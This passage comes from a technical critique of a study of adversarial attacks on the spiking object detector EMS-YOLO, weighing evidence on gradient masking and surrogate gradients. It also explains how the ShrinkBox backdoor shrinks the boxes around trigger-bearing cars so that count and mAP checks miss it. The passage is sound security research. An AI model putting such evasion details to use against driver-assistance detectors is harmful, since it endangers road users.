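The loss may also have steered the search towards boxes that DRR does not count. PGD minimised the sum of all confidence scores, whereas DRR counts only the boxes above 0.25. Suppose a detector gives five objects a score of 0.8 and 10,000 empty boxes a score of 0.01. Halving the scores of the empty boxes lowers the sum by 50, while erasing all five detections lowers it by only 4. An attack can therefore reduce its loss substantially and still leave many boxes above the threshold. The final loss from each search would help to separate these explanations, but the main text reports only DRR, mAP and QCI.

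Suppression returned as the attacks took more steps. With 100 steps of PGD, QCI fell from +63.0 to +5.6. With 100 steps of APGD, DRR was 89.0%, the loss of mAP was 89.4% and QCI was +0.4, so count and accuracy again fell by almost the same proportion. Kang and Baek say that the runs with 20, 50 and 100 steps confirm that ten steps were enough, but they also say that adding steps gradually restores suppression, as one would expect if ten steps were too few.

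When Kang and Baek replaced the sum of confidence scores with a loss based on the margin between raw scores, the effect was milder. At a budget of 8, this attack removed 69.1% of the boxes and left an mAP of 0.063, for a QCI of +18.9. The decoupling therefore doesn't depend entirely on one loss, but its size varies with the loss used.

A defender still has to cope with the ten-step images, whether or not the search that produced them had finished, because they lie within the budget, take little compute to find, and make EMS-YOLO output mostly false objects. The comparison between detectors is the weaker part of the argument. Ten steps were enough to stop YOLOv3-tiny from outputting detections but not enough to stop EMS-YOLO, so the difference could come from how easily PGD can search each network.

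### The defence of the gradients

Kang and Baek anticipated the objection that misleading gradients had spoiled the search, and they give three replies.

The first is that EMS-YOLO passes the transfer check, because perturbations made on other detectors did much less damage than PGD on EMS-YOLO itself. Kang and Baek call them inert, with a QCI of −13 or lower on EMS-YOLO. (Unless accuracy improved, the transferred images must still have removed at least 13% of the boxes.)

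*Attacking the Spike* (Nuo Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) found that attacks on image classifiers generally transfer poorly between spiking and ordinary networks. Weak transfer is therefore likely whether EMS-YOLO's gradients are good or bad, which makes this test less informative.

The second reply is an experiment with a modified attack, the Focused Membrane Probe (FMP). It minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{FMP}}=L_{\mathrm{det}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\ell\in D}\mathrm{MSE}\big(U_\ell(x+\delta),\,U_\ell(x)\big)$$

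$L_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the sum of confidence scores, as before. $U_\ell$ stands for the membrane potentials in layer $\ell$, $D$ is the set of spiking layers, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the potentials on the attacked image and on the clean one. Because of the minus sign, the attack is now optimised to disturb the membrane potentials as well as lower the scores. If $\lambda$ is 0, the probe is the same as PGD.

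With $\lambda$ = 0.5 and a budget of 8, the probe raised the loss of mAP on EMS-YOLO from 92.0% to 94.4%. It changed the loss of mAP on the other three spiking detectors by at most half a percentage point. Kang and Baek argue that a probe could not affect one detector selectively if that detector's gradients carried no information.

That is a fair argument that the gradients are not completely useless, but a search can also fail when gradients are only partly reliable. The effect is also small. A gain of 2.4 percentage points corresponds to a fall in mAP from about 0.042 to 0.030, while clean mAP varied by up to 0.03 between runs. Adding any term to the loss changes the search's path, and that alone might help a search that stopped too early, whether or not the term involves the membrane.

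The third reply is that DRR rises steadily with the number of steps. This is good evidence that the gradients point towards suppression, but equally good evidence that the ten-step search had not reached it.

A more direct test would repeat the attack with different surrogate gradients, because the choice of surrogate has a large effect on attacks against spiking classifiers. Nuo Xu and colleagues ran APGD at a budget of about 8 on a spiking classifier trained with small photographs, changing only the surrogate. The attack succeeded on 94.6% of images with the best surrogate, 75.1% with a rectangular one and 17.4% with the worst. Schmolli and colleagues warn that attacking only with the surrogate used in training can make a classifier seem more secure than it is. They try several surrogates and count a classifier as robust on an image only if every version of the attack fails.

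Kang and Baek say their controls rule out the type of surrogate gradient as an explanation, but their main text describes no attack on EMS-YOLO with a second surrogate. If a better surrogate removed nearly all the boxes within ten steps, Quality Corruption would look like an artifact of the attack's gradient approximation. The evidence that it is a property of the network would be much stronger if the false boxes persisted with every surrogate.

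A spiking network can also resist attacks for reasons other than faulty gradients. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) links the unexpected resilience of one family of spiking classifiers to gradients that are zero at most positions, after checking that gradient masking was not responsible. EMS-YOLO could share this property, and PGD would then need more steps simply because the network is harder to attack.

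### One detector with several possible causes

Kang and Baek acknowledge that their main limitation is that only one model shows the effect. They also used only one dataset, made up of ordinary photographs, and did not test event cameras or physical objects. They call their claim observational and leave open whether the three chip conditions cause the effect or only coincide with it.

Their comparison cannot settle whether spikes matter, because EMS-YOLO differs from the other detectors in its backbone and training history as well as its binary spikes. Even YOLOv3-tiny, which they call their strongest control, has a different backbone. Su and colleagues trained a non-spiking network with the same structure as EMS-YOLO, and attacking that closer control would show the effect of spikes much more clearly.

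Su and colleagues also trained a smaller version of EMS-YOLO with one, three, five and seven time steps, and mAP rose from 0.328 to 0.383. With a single step, a neuron has no earlier potential to carry over, so it reduces to a simple threshold. If the smaller network kept its boxes under attack at five steps but not at one, that would suggest the membrane dynamics were responsible. If it kept them at both, the cause would have to be something else. These experiments need no new type of detector, so the shortage of published models only partly justifies relying on one.

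There seems to be no independent replication yet. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) attacks an event-camera spiking detector, but it uses a backdoor that targets availability, so it does not test whether ordinary PGD produces Quality Corruption.

### Ordinary detectors that keep or add boxes

TOG and DAG can cause failures that preserve the detection count on ordinary detectors as well as spiking ones, by changing the labels. Daedalus, which also attacks ordinary detectors, interferes with non-maximum suppression and produces a dense mass of false boxes.

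Kang and Baek acknowledge all three attacks but reply that each has an explicit objective of this kind, whereas EMS-YOLO produced false boxes under an attack meant to remove boxes. This difference helps predict what the simplest attack will do, but it matters less for choosing a defence, because the attacker picks the objective and a count monitor that cannot detect wrong labels was already inadequate for ordinary detectors.

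*ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure that even QCI would often miss. Its backdoor makes an ordinary detector, YOLOv9m, draw slightly undersized boxes around cars carrying a trigger. The number of boxes and their labels stay the same. A collision-warning system that estimates distance from box size then places the car too far away. The average distance error rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres.

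Shahzad and colleagues report that mAP does not fall, but they scored the shrunken boxes against annotations shrunk in the same way. With correct annotations, the result would depend on the car's distance. If distance is inversely proportional to box height, a car at 20 metres appears to be at 25 when its box's height and width shrink by a fifth. The smaller box lies inside the true one and has 64% of its area, so its IoU is 0.64 and it still counts as correct at the usual threshold of 0.5. The same five-metre shift for a car at 10 metres gives an IoU of 0.44, which counts as an error.

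So for cars more than about 12 metres away, neither the count nor mAP@50 would change, and QCI would be zero, which is supposed to confirm that coupling holds. A stricter IoU threshold or a direct check of the estimated distance would reveal the smaller boxes. An error of five metres in that estimate is about a third of the braking distance at 30 miles per hour.
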